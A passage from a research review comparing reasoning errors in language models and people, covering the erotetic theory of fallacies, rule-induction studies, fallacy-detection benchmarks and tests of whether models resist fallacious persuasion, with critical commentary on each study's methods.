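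Models can also learn to ignore distractions. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that these impaired both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on problems unlike those in the training set. Lee and colleagues found that the training method mattered more than exposure to distractors alone. Training the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate correct answers lowered its average score with look-alikes from 24.6 to 16.7, whereas rewarding it for correct answers raised the score to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4.

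## Do models make the mistakes people make?

Irrelevant details and believable conclusions mislead both people and models, but the two may still go wrong in different ways. Testing this requires comparing their wrong answers, since two reasoners can have the same error rate but make different mistakes. The question "What follows from these premises?" has countless wrong answers, so if people and a model keep giving the same one, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

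To compare models' mistakes with people's, an experimenter needs to know in advance which wrong answer people will give. One theory of human reasoning is precise enough for a computer program to predict that answer.

### The erotetic theory of reasoning

In *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning*, Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013) proposed that people treat one premise as a question and the next as an answer to it. "Erotetic" means "concerning questions".

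*Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites unpublished data in which 60 per cent of people accepted an invalid conclusion about a card game. The first premise is that either Mary holds an ace and another player holds a king, or John holds a queen and another player holds a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. The conclusion is that Mary has an ace. This does not follow, because John may have a queen, Bill a jack and Sally a king, while Mary has only a two.

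According to the theory, people reach the wrong answer in three steps:

1. The first premise raises a question with two alternatives: Mary's ace with somebody's king, or John's queen with somebody's jack.
2. The second premise serves as the answer. The reasoner keeps the alternative that shares most with it and drops the other. Only the first alternative mentions a king, so John's queen disappears.
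3. Mary has an ace in the one remaining alternative, so the reasoner concludes that she has an ace.

The error occurs in the second step, when the reasoner drops the possibility that John has a queen only because it is a poorer match, even though it is compatible with Sally having a king. The reasoner could prevent this by asking whether Sally has a king before learning that she does. Each alternative would then split into a version with her king and a version without it. The second premise would fit one version of each, so John's queen would remain possible. In the theory, a conclusion that would survive every such question is in "erotetic equilibrium", and such conclusions are classically valid.

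The same steps also produce good reasoning. "If there is an ace, there is a king" raises two alternatives, an ace with a king or no ace. Learning that there is an ace selects the first alternative, which gives the valid conclusion that there is a king (modus ponens). But learning that there is a king also selects the first alternative, which gives the invalid conclusion that there is an ace (affirming the consequent). Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) argue in *Humans in Humans Out* that a language model could pick up human fallacies from text that contains mostly sound reasoning, because the same procedure produces both.

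The evidence about people goes beyond this one card problem. In *Illusory inferences*, Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015) found across four experiments that premises with "some" produce fallacies like those produced by "or". *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction* offers a different explanation, based on Bayesian confirmation theory, which concerns how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Models and people could therefore make the errors that the erotetic theory predicts without going through the three steps.

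### Three generations of GPT

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave three OpenAI models 61 problems from Koralus's book on the theory. The problems covered logic, probability and decision-making, and included Wason's card task. The researchers posed each problem in two forms, asking in one what, if anything, followed, and in the other whether the conclusion predicted by the theory followed.

| Share of the 61 problems (%) | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
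|---|---|---|---|
| States a correct conclusion | 56 | 48 | 64 |
| States the predicted fallacy | 18 | 33 | 34 |
| Judges a given conclusion correctly | 48 | 52 | 72 |
| Accepts the predicted fallacy | 18 | 23 | 20 |

The second row is the main result. The percentages are shares of all 61 problems, and the change looks larger as a share of the errors. The fallacies that the theory predicts people will commit made up 11 of GPT-3's 27 wrong answers and 20 of GPT-3.5's 32. GPT-4 made the fewest mistakes, and 21 of its 22 were predicted fallacies.

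The last row shows no such rise, since none of its differences is statistically significant. GPT-4 stated fallacies significantly more often than it accepted them, so it sometimes drew conclusions it would have rejected if someone else had proposed them.

The problem set was small and came from the book that presents the theory. Some of the problems are classics that may have been in GPT-4's training data, perhaps alongside a discussion of how people usually get them wrong. The researchers reworded several problems to reduce this risk.

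They also tested a remedy that the theory suggests. On problems where a model had committed a fallacy, they asked it to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. GPT-3.5 then avoided 14 of its 17 fallacies, compared with four when the prompt only told it to reason step by step. GPT-4 avoided seven of 19 with the question prompt and eight with the step-by-step prompt. If GPT-4's errors came from dropping alternatives too early, the question prompt should have done better than the step-by-step one.

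### Problems built to provoke a fallacy

Richardson and colleagues ran a much larger test, using new problems that no model could have memorised. Their program, PyETR, calculates the conclusion that the erotetic theory predicts from a set of premises. It made random changes to textbook problems, such as adding a condition or a "not", and kept the 383 new problems for which the predicted conclusion was a fallacy.

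The researchers then set the problems in 12 mostly fantastical worlds. In one, an alchemist has found that either cosmic dust is transmuting and vital mercury bends time, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that cosmic dust grants immortality. The tempting conclusion, that vital mercury affects spirits, does not follow.

Thirty-eight models said what followed, if anything. GPT-4.1-mini, which did not see the premises, translated each reply into logical notation. Software then checked whether the conclusion followed and, if not, whether the theory predicted it. The measure of interest was

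fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all incorrect answers

The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Models with higher ratings tended to have higher fallacy rates, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.49 when the researchers used the amount of training computation instead of the ratings. Correctness averaged 40.6 per cent, ranged from 18.6 to 91.7 per cent, and had no relation to the ratings (r = 0.004).

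### A larger share of errors or more errors

A correlation of 0.36 is moderate. Differences in rating account for about 13 per cent of the variation in fallacy rates. With 38 models, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.6. Many of the models were versions of one another, so they were not 38 independent cases.

Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that the predicted human-like fallacies made up a larger share of errors in models with higher ratings. They found no significant relation between a model's rating and how often it committed those fallacies, so their data do not support their statement that more capable models become "significantly more likely to commit human-like reasoning errors". The version published at the ICLR conference, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2026),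 has a more cautious title and limits the claim to the share of errors.

The researchers' statistics on reversing the premises imply how many fallacies each model committed. For o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, reversal removed half the fallacies with a test statistic of 0.58, which fits a fall from two fallacies to one. The same calculation gives these approximate counts for the original premise order.

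| Model | Place by rating (of 38) | Predicted fallacies in 383 problems |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 65 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 2 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 3 | 110 |
| o1-mini | 6 | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 12 | 125 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 38 | 6 |

The three top-rated models differ by a factor of more than four. Mistral 7B, at the bottom, committed few of the predicted fallacies, but this doesn't show skill, because its errors could take many other forms. Weak models may give garbled or eccentric conclusions, while strong ones usually state something short and definite about the items in the question. A short, definite conclusion is more likely to match the predicted one, so clearer answers could explain part of the correlation.

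The lack of any relation between rating and correctness is also hard to interpret because of how the software scored the answer "nothing follows". It counted an answer as correct if it was a logical consequence of the premises, and it represented "nothing follows" as an empty conclusion, which is a trivial consequence of any premises. In one of the paper's examples, Google's Gemma 2 9B replies that it cannot draw a definite conclusion, and the researchers present this as a fallacy avoided. A model that always gave this reply would apparently score 100 per cent, and so would one that always repeated a premise. A model that avoided drawing conclusions could therefore outscore a better reasoner that attempted more informative answers.

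The design also leaves out two useful comparisons. The set includes only problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, so it can't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, or whether they do better when the erotetic procedure leads to the right answer. Nobody gave the 383 problems to people either, so "human-like" here means "predicted by a theory of how people reason". The theory's record on card problems does not guarantee that it is right about long, computer-generated ones. Some of these are odd, such as one that presents as a discovery the trivial fact that a moon either is or is not visible to the naked eye.

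Finally, the result describes an earlier generation of models, most of which answered quickly. In the printed prompts, the researchers asked for an immediate answer, and reasoning models could use at most 2,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving one. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier. The researchers excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest, because more than a fifth of its answers could not be interpreted by their software.

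These results are consistent with the finding that belief bias is small or absent in the best recent models. Suppose a weak model makes 60 errors in 100 problems, 15 of them human-like, and a strong one makes 20 errors, 10 of them human-like. The human-like share doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, although the number of human-like errors falls by a third. The two lines of research also concern different mistakes. Nobody has prior beliefs about whether vital mercury affects spirits, so a model could stop judging arguments by believability and still drop alternatives too early.

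### Reversing the premises

The erotetic theory implies that a reasoner is less likely to drop John's queen if Sally's king comes first, because there is no question yet for it to answer. Experiments with people have found this effect. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica also saw it in GPT-4, on a single problem. The model committed the fallacy when "There is a king" came after the alternatives, but not when it came before.

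Richardson and colleagues reversed the order of the premises in their whole set of problems. Depending on the model, between 20 and 88 per cent of the fallacies became correct answers, and the change was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation with ratings, because the researchers changed premise order itself, which the theory identifies as a cause of the error. It also counts against the rules hypothesis for these models, since a reasoner who judges by form alone would give the same answer in either order.

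The size of the effect is uncertain. In the paper's printed example, the topic changes along with the order, from psychic powers to engineered organisms. Some answers might have changed because of the new topic alone, or if the model had answered the original question again. The scoring problem also applies here, because reversal could make a model more hesitant without making it reason better.

### Everyday cause and effect

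In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave the same 433 questions to models and people rather than rely on a theory's predictions. The questions were about everyday events, not formal validity. For example, some soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? The official answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove.

The 142 participants answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50. The 46 models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people found difficult. The closest match was Google's gemma-4-12b, which scored only 61 per cent. Its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy across the 22 combinations of topic and question format. The agreement was weaker on individual questions.

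Irrelevant changes of content had large effects on people's answers. 79 per cent correctly said that coffee on a table would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said the same of stew. People were also twice as likely to think the table got wet when an empty teapot fell over as when an empty jar did. Models made both errors too.

The stew result is probably only partly a failure of reasoning. As with the small kiwis, readers may assume that the detail matters, and that somebody who turns on a stove near a stew means to heat the stew. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the coffee story mentions the stove too. People seem to have filled in missing details from what usually happens to coffee and to stew.

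A second group of participants saw questions again after getting them wrong. The odds of a wrong answer were almost four times as high if the person had been wrong the first time. People tended to repeat the mistake and could give reasons for it, so inattention does not explain the errors either. Studdiford and Lupyan switched off parts of gemma-4-12b and found that its match with people depended much more on the parts sensitive to a question's content than on those sensitive to its structure.

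The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 per cent, well above the participants, and their answers were a poorer guide to where people went wrong. This does not contradict the finding that stronger models make more human-like errors, because the two papers measure different things. Richardson and colleagues looked only at wrong answers and asked what share of them the theory predicted. Studdiford and Lupyan asked how well a model's results across all questions predicted people's. A model that avoids most human mistakes must do worse on that measure, even if all its remaining mistakes are ones people make. Studdiford and Lupyan also had graded scores for most models but only right-or-wrong scores for these two, which would weaken the match somewhat.

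### Learning an unstated rule

Two learners can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) found this in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using a task about an invented word. The learner sees small groups of shapes that vary in size and colour, decides which shapes are "wudsy", and then sees the right answers. One rule might be that blue things are wudsy. A harder one is that an object is wudsy if it shares its colour with another object in the group.

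There were 112 rules. In an earlier experiment, about 22 people had answered for each list of examples, and the language models received the same lists as text. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, after most of the learning had happened.

| Accuracy (%) | 34 rules built from "and", "or" and "not" | 78 rules that also compare or count objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93 | 79 |
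| GPT-4 | 99 | 74 |
| Gemma 7B | 97 | 78 |

These scores suggest that models and people learn about equally well, but the rules that GPT-4 stated were often wrong. When Loo and colleagues asked it to describe its rule as it went along, its final description was equivalent to the true rule for 44 per cent of the simpler rules and for none of the harder ones. Its explanations were connected to its answers, since its stated rule agreed with its own labels about 96 per cent of the time, but it tended to form rules by combining features of the objects it had seen. When the true rule was "the only blue circle in the group", GPT-4 proposed "small blue circle", which fitted 98 per cent of the examples so far.

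This is a borderline case for the three hypotheses. GPT-4 formed a rule and followed it, but the rule was often a list of past cases that would fail on a well-chosen new example. People may do something similar. The earlier experimenters found participants' descriptions too vague to analyse, so nobody knows how often people would have stated the true rule.

Loo and colleagues then trained Gemma 7B further on people's answers, mistakes included, and tested it on new lists of examples. For each object, they compared the probability the model gave to "wudsy" with the share of people who chose it. The model accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers, more than the previous best account of people's behaviour on this task, a program that builds rules from a fixed stock of logical concepts. When the researchers trained Gemma on the correct answers instead, it reached 92.7 per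 cent accuracy but accounted for only 57.6 per cent of the variation. Success at the task therefore explains only part of the resemblance to people.

The resemblance held when the researchers left 20 of the rules out of training, though those rules shared parts with others that stayed in. It did not extend to a rule about the majority colour in a group, an idea that none of the 112 rules used. The comparison with the rival program also somewhat favours Gemma, because training adjusted more than 100 million of its parameters, about 2 per cent of the total, which gives it a great deal of freedom to fit human answers.

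### Shared errors and the three hypotheses

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern-matching in everyday problems, where the details usually matter, and that this does not prevent either from also representing abstract structure. Critics often treat a model's sensitivity to irrelevant content as proof that it matches patterns and does not reason. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that by this standard people do not reason either.

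If they are right, a human-like error tells us little about which of the three hypotheses is true of a model, because the same question remains open for people. Loo and colleagues describe a long dispute among psychologists. Some think human reasoning never fully separates form from content, while others think people have sound logical abilities but are hindered by limited memory or by misunderstanding the question. Studdiford and Lupyan cite the repeated mistakes in their retest as evidence that human errors shouldn't be dismissed as slips. Repetition does rule out random slips, but a person who misreads a question the same way twice will also repeat the mistake.

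Models and people can also make the same error for different reasons. A model trained on many human mistakes may reproduce them, as McKenzie and colleagues suspected in the modus tollens contest. Training Gemma on human answers about wudsy objects made its own answers more humanlike, which shows that this can happen. The question itself may also mislead any sensible reader, as the one about the stew probably does.

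Removing a suspected cause of errors is more informative than finding that models and people make the same ones. Researchers can do this, for example, by reversing the premises or giving a model more room to reason. The erotetic theory implies that extra room should help, because a reasoner who reconsiders the alternatives can restore one dropped too soon. The model o1-mini committed only two fallacies in 383 problems, which fits this prediction but also fits the unreliable-rules hypothesis. Its training also differed from that of the other models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of written reasoning.

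## Recognising a fallacy and resisting one

In the erotetic problems, models had to draw their own conclusions. Dealing with someone else's conclusions involves three different tasks. Suppose someone argues, "Sometimes flu vaccines don't work; therefore vaccines are useless." Detection means saying whether the argument is fallacious. Naming means identifying the type of fallacy, here a faulty generalisation. Resistance means still correctly answering that vaccines are useful after someone has pressed the argument. A model could succeed at any one of these tasks and fail at the others.

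Most of the fallacies in this research are informal, so a truth table can't show whether a text contains one. The official answers therefore rest on human judgement.

### Early collections of fallacies

The vaccine argument comes from LOGIC, a dataset that Jin and colleagues published in 2022. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of 2,449 fallacies of 13 types, mostly from quiz websites. A companion set, LOGICCLIMATE, has 1,079 fallacies from news articles about climate change. MAFALDA, which Helwe and colleagues published in 2024, distinguishes 23 types, but *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 90 per cent of MAFALDA's 9,785 texts have no label.

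People often disagree about fallacy labels. In Singh (2026), *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, two annotators judged 60 arguments, mostly from online discussions, and agreed on 88 per cent. One disputed case was "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist". One annotator saw a false dilemma that ignored agnostics, and the other thought the conclusion followed from the definition of "atheist". They also disagreed about "Think of the poor families being torn apart!", which may be an illegitimate appeal to pity or a fair moral point. A model's answer can differ from the official label on such a text without being wrong.

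Models score lower on naming fallacies than on detecting them. In *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests on argumentation, scores for naming fallacies in the LOGIC dataset ranged from 0.21 to 0.51. Some errors were incomplete answers rather than misjudgements. On one text, Qwen3-32B considered several fallacies at length but stopped before settling on the right one, an appeal to emotion.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

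Lalwani and colleagues built a system, NL2FOL, that translates an argument into first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if") and then searches for a counterexample. In one of their examples, a speaker has met one tall man with a love of cheese and concludes that every tall person likes it. The system handles this argument in five steps:

1. A language model separates the claim (a tall man loved to eat cheese) from the conclusion (all tall people like cheese).
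2. It lists the things and properties involved, such as people, cheese, being tall and liking.
3. It adds background knowledge, here that loving cheese and liking cheese go together.
4. It combines all this into a formula that reads "if the background and the claim are true, the conclusion is true".
5. A solver, a program that looks for situations in which formulas are true, tries to make that formula false.

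Without the background knowledge, the formula is

∃x(Tall(x) ∧ Love(x, cheese)) ⇒ ∀y(Tall(y) ⇒ Like(y, cheese))

where ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y". The solver finds a situation in which John is tall and likes cheese, and Jane is tall but need not like it. That is a counterexample, so the system reports a fallacy.

LOGIC has no acceptable arguments, so Lalwani and colleagues added some from another dataset. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are fallacies with the share of fallacies that the system flags.

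| F1 score (%) | LOGIC | LOGICCLIMATE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o asked directly | 96 | 58 |
| GPT-4o inside NL2FOL | 78 | 80 |

When asked directly, GPT-4o flagged only 42 per cent of the climate fallacies. Lalwani and colleagues suspect that the model's high score on LOGIC partly reflects training on the quiz websites that supplied LOGIC's examples. The valid arguments added to the test may also have made it too easy. They describe everyday scenes, such as a boy jumping on a skateboard and therefore doing a skateboarding trick, and a model could tell them from quiz questions without assessing the logic.

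The F1 score on LOGIC fell from 78 to 66 per cent when GPT-4o replaced the solver as judge of the formulas. Similarly, the small model of Kartáč and colleagues did worse than a prover on formulas the model itself had produced.

Missing background knowledge accounted for 54 of the 100 errors that the researchers examined. For example, the system wrongly flagged "Two dogs are fighting in a field. Consequently, the two dogs are outside" because its formula did not state that fields are outdoors.

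Even with better background knowledge, a solver would still make mistakes, because it tests validity and many fallacies are not failures of validity. A circular argument is valid, so it has no counterexample. A false dilemma may be valid but have a false premise. An equivocation can pass if the translation gives both senses of a word the same symbol. A solver can also find counterexamples to most good everyday arguments, because they make their conclusions only probable. The method therefore suits fallacies such as hasty generalisation, where the conclusion plainly claims more than the premises.

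### Fallacies generated by rule

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, used logic to write fallacies. They first collected 502 posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately bad science questions. One question, "Why do meteors always land in craters?", reverses cause and effect. Another, about why smoking cures salmon if it is so bad for you, equivocates on "cures". Three of their 14 fallacy types made up about 80 per cent of the posts, so they built a generator, SmartyPat, to supply examples of the rarer types.

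SmartyPat uses Prolog, a programming language that finds every combination of stated facts that satisfies a given rule. One rule produces "improper transposition", the reversal of a conditional, which is also the error in affirming the consequent. The rule requires that A and X each imply B, and that neither A nor X implies the other. For example, rain and sprinklers both make the ground wet, so it is a mistake to infer rain from wet ground.

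Anthropic's Claude 3.7 proposed new facts to fit each rule, Prolog kept the combinations that satisfied it, and Claude turned them into 20 sentences for each of 11 types of fallacy. Prolog can check only that the facts have the right form, so a false fact from Claude could still make an example wrong. But the rules did help Claude produce the intended types. GPT-4o rated how well each sentence fitted its type, with averages of 2.8 to 3 out of 3, compared with 1.8 to 2.6 when Claude wrote fallacies directly.

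Xu and colleagues mixed the fallacies with 502 ordinary sentences from the web and tested nine models. The models missed almost no fallacies but flagged many ordinary sentences, and reasoning models tended to flag more of them. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning hurts detection because models then apply overly strict standards.

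The prompt may also explain the pattern. It introduced the material as "sentences with logical errors", so a model that found an error everywhere was partly following the prompt. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was also an exception to the pattern, with the third-best F1 score. The comparison was mostly between different models, not between shorter and longer reasoning by the same model.

To name a fallacy, each model gave a ranked list of fallacy types. A correct type in position i added 1/i points to the score, and a wrong one subtracted 1/i. A single correct answer therefore scored 1, but a correct answer followed by two wrong ones scored 1 − 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. Reasoning models tended to do better on this measure, and o3-mini did best. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) attribute the advantage to structured reasoning in the version published at the AAAI conference.

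Shorter lists explain at least part of o3-mini's advantage over GPT-4o. On the Reddit posts, o3-mini gave 1,139 labels, the fewest of any model, while GPT-4o gave 1,382. Averaged over 11 types, o3-mini's list included the correct type for 38 per cent of the Reddit posts and 75 per cent of the generated sentences, compared with 41 and 87 per cent for GPT-4o. So o3-mini added fewer wrong labels than GPT-4o but did not recognise more fallacies. The results for DeepSeek's models better support the researchers' explanation, since the reasoning model R1 outscored the ordinary V3 with lists of nearly the same length.

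The results on reversed conditionals show that a model can detect fallacies reliably but rarely name them correctly. Of the 20 generated examples, o3-mini correctly named 95 per cent, Claude 3.5 named 5 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B named none. Yet all the models had near-zero rates of missed fallacies, so Claude and Llama must usually have detected an error but given it the wrong name.

### False alarms on good arguments

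Singh studied false alarms in fallacy detection using 300 arguments, half of them fallacious. About 60 per cent of the acceptable ones contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", which also appear in many fallacies. Singh trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect fallacies using CoCoLoFa, a dataset of news comments with eight types of fallacy. The model wrongly flagged 64.0 per cent of the acceptable arguments. For example, it flagged the argument that the speaker should go to the gym more often because studies show exercise is good for the heart.

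Singh then had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of similarly worded arguments, one acceptable and one fallacious. Adding the pairs to the training data cut the detector's false alarm rate by 58 per cent, to 26.7 per cent, and raised the share of fallacies it caught from 84.0 to 95.3 per cent.

Singh's pairs isolate logic less well than intended. One begins "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours" and concludes either that he is probably hungry or that he must be a terrible guitar player. In another, a plant dies either from lack of light or from rock music. A detector trained on such pairs could learn to flag sudden changes of subject or implausible conclusions, and the latter would be a form of belief bias. The training clearly removed some bad cues but may have introduced others.

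Singh also gave the 300 arguments to two Llama models, with different prompts.

| Detector | Prompt | Good arguments flagged (%) | Fallacies flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa with the pairs | None needed | 26.7 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classify as "valid" or "fallacy" | 9.3 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?" | 54.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Classify as "valid" or "fallacy" | 18.7 | 98.7 |
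| Llama 3.3 70B | "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?" | 74.0 | 100.0 |

Both Llama models beat the trained detector with the first prompt, but with the second they flagged most of the good arguments as fallacious. The arguments were the same, so the extra false alarms can't be due to an inability to tell good arguments from fallacious ones. Asking about a fallacy seems to have made the models more likely to answer "yes". The unreliable-rules hypothesis predicts this kind of performance error, though the results from the first prompt don't show whether the models used logic or surface cues to tell the arguments apart.

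### Recognising a type of argument, not its misuse

In a follow-up paper, *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) argue that detectors learn to recognise types of argument. They use Walton's argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning that come with questions for testing them. Citing an expert is one scheme. A climate argument that cites a climatologist is acceptable, but it becomes a fallacy if it cites a talk-show host instead.

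To test whether a detector can distinguish fallacies from good arguments, a dataset must include good arguments that use the same schemes as its fallacies, such as appeal to an expert. Two annotators checked 183 texts labelled "no fallacy" in four datasets, including MAFALDA and CoCoLoFa, and found three such arguments. A detector that flags every appeal to an expert would therefore do well on these datasets.

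Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments. A classifier trained on the CoCoLoFa dataset flagged 58.9 per cent of these arguments as fallacious, compared with 16.6 per cent of the dataset's own acceptable comments. Three people checked a sample of 72 new arguments and judged 67 acceptable, so fallacies in the new arguments do not explain the difference.

The researchers also wrote a control set of arguments on the same topics but with different schemes. For example, an argument about climate experts might become one about the consequences of a climate policy. The classifier gave 85.9 per cent of these the fallacy label that matched their new scheme and 0.4 per cent the label of the original fallacy. It labelled arguments by their scheme, regardless of whether anyone had misused it, as the pattern hypothesis predicts. A classifier that flags 59 per cent of good arguments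 could still have some ability to distinguish them from bad ones if it flags bad ones more often.

The evidence is weaker for general-purpose models, which answered without written reasoning.

| Good arguments flagged (%) | CoCoLoFa's own | New, same scheme as a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1 | 37.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5 | 33.0 |

These figures come from a prompt that asked the models to name the fallacy. When the prompt asked only whether there was one, all three models flagged the new arguments less often than the dataset's own. Giving the models a list of fallacy names may have made them more likely to report a match. Whatever the reason, a language model's false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

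### Holding on to a correct answer

A model that can identify a fallacy when asked may still be persuaded by one in conversation. In LOGICOM, an early test of this by Payandeh and colleagues, one model tried to persuade another in a debate overseen by a third. The second model often changed its position. But the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether the school day should be longer, and Shen and colleagues object that changing position on such a topic is not an error.

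Their own test, LoFa, uses 1,952 factual questions with known answers, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust (oxygen). Language models wrote arguments for a wrong answer to each question, using ten types of fallacy, for a total of 19,492 entries. Each trial has three stages:

1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the trial ends.
2. The model hears the false claim with no argument ("The most abundant element is not oxygen"). If it accepts the claim, the trial ends.
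3. The model hears up to three arguments that use one type of fallacy, and answers the question again after each.

The resistance score after k arguments is

LFR@k = eligible trials with no wrong answer after k arguments / all eligible trials

where an eligible trial is one that reaches the third stage. If 400 trials reach it and the model switches to a wrong answer in 100 of them within three arguments, LFR@3 is 75 per cent. "Don't know" counts as resistance.

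The table gives LFR@3 for four of the six models, averaged over the four sets of questions. The averages are recalculated from the scores on each set because several published averages do not match those scores.

| Fallacy (resistance in %) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 56 | 80 | 29 | 87 |
| Straw man | 59 | 78 | 57 | 85 |
| Appeal to authority | 40 | 67 | 80 | 80 |
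| Ad hominem (attacking the person) | 74 | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Red herring | 75 | 91 | 89 | 95 |
| False dilemma | 68 | 84 | 74 | 91 |
| Slippery slope | 73 | 91 | 88 | 88 |
| False cause | 67 | 89 | 86 | 93 |
| Hasty generalisation | 76 | 88 | 85 | 94 |
| Circular reasoning | 70 | 89 | 93 | 93 |

The red herring was the least effective fallacy against GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. On the first set of questions, Llama 3.1 405B resisted 90 per cent of red herrings but only 19 per cent of equivocations. The red herring results contradict Shen and colleagues' conclusion that models are most vulnerable to fallacies of "distraction and distortion", the first five in the table, which include both red herrings and equivocations.

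The paper also groups the fallacies inconsistently. One table counts false cause as a distraction and appeal to authority as flawed reasoning, but the results table reverses them. With the results table's grouping, GPT-4's average resistance is 80 per cent to distractions and 88 per cent to flawed reasoning. With the other grouping, the averages are 85 and 84 per cent, so the difference nearly disappears. The scores support a narrower conclusion, that equivocation and straw men worked well against Llama and appeals to authority worked well against the GPT models.

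Larger Llama models resisted fallacies more often overall, with rates of 62, 70 and 77 per cent for the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Equivocation was again an exception: the 70-billion-parameter model resisted it 20 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Bad logic or false information

In one printed conversation, Llama 70B correctly answers that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup. The persuader argues that Brazil was the true host because of its football culture, its players and finally its television rights. In the first round, the model identifies the change of meaning, pointing out that "host" normally means the country that organises the event. By the third round it has still conceded that Brazil was a host "in a sense", and it then chooses Brazil as its answer. Perhaps it had adopted the persuader's definition for the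 sake of the conversation, in which case the wrong answer came more from losing track of the question than from losing the fact.

Appeals to authority raise a different problem because they contain invented evidence. DeepSeek-R1 supplied false facts for the writers to use, and one argument cites a fictitious head of a geological union whose analysis of 10,000 samples found that silicon makes up 62 per cent of the crust. If that analysis existed, it would be a good reason to reconsider. A model persuaded by it has accepted misinformation, but may have reasoned sensibly from it. The second stage of the trial doesn't control for this, because it presents the false claim without evidence. A better control would present the same invented facts in a well-constructed argument.

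The arguments also differ in how absurd they are. One red herring about the Earth's crust moves from asteroid impacts to messages from aliens, and one circular argument includes the claim that its circular logic is flawless. High resistance to these may be due more to how they are written than to the type of fallacy.

Prompting GPT-4 to think step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points on the first set of questions, but its resistance to appeals to authority fell by 2 points. More careful reasoning would probably not help much with these appeals if the problem is the false evidence rather than the inference.

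### Newer evidence on persuasion

The models in LoFa date from 2025 or earlier, and Shen and colleagues included no reasoning models. A larger medical experiment suggests that a fallacy can even make a false claim less convincing to models. Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. When a prompt added that many people agreed with a false statement, the models were almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept it, according to heise's *Medical False Statements*. Most of the ten fallacies made the models less likely to accept false statements.

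Appeals to authority and slippery slopes were the exceptions. Medical Brief reports that models accepted 34.6 per cent of false claims that came with an expert's endorsement. The results agree with LoFa that GPT models are susceptible to appeals to authority, but LoFa found that GPT-4 resisted slippery slopes better than almost any other fallacy. The effect of a fallacy evidently depends on the subject and wording as well as its type. The drop for appeals to popular opinion could reflect a pattern, though a useful one, of treating "many people say" as a sign of misinformation. A careful human reader might also be suspicious of a medical claim supported by such a poor reason.

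*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), models also changed their answers less often when a prompt told them to check each message's logic and evidence and look for unsupported claims.

A model that never changed its answer would score 100 per cent on LoFa, because every trial starts from a correct answer. Greater resistance therefore does not always mean better reasoning. To distinguish good reasoning from a tendency to keep any answer, an experimenter would also have to present good arguments to models that had started with a wrong answer.

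## Proofs and working notes checked line by line

A model that gives a right answer, or sticks to one under pressure, may still have reasoned badly to reach it. Researchers have to check the steps as well as the conclusion to find out.

Natural deduction is a way of writing proofs that makes this possible. Every line is a premise, a temporary assumption, or something that follows from earlier lines by a named rule. Here is a four-line example:

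1. If the pitch is wet, the match is off. (Premise)
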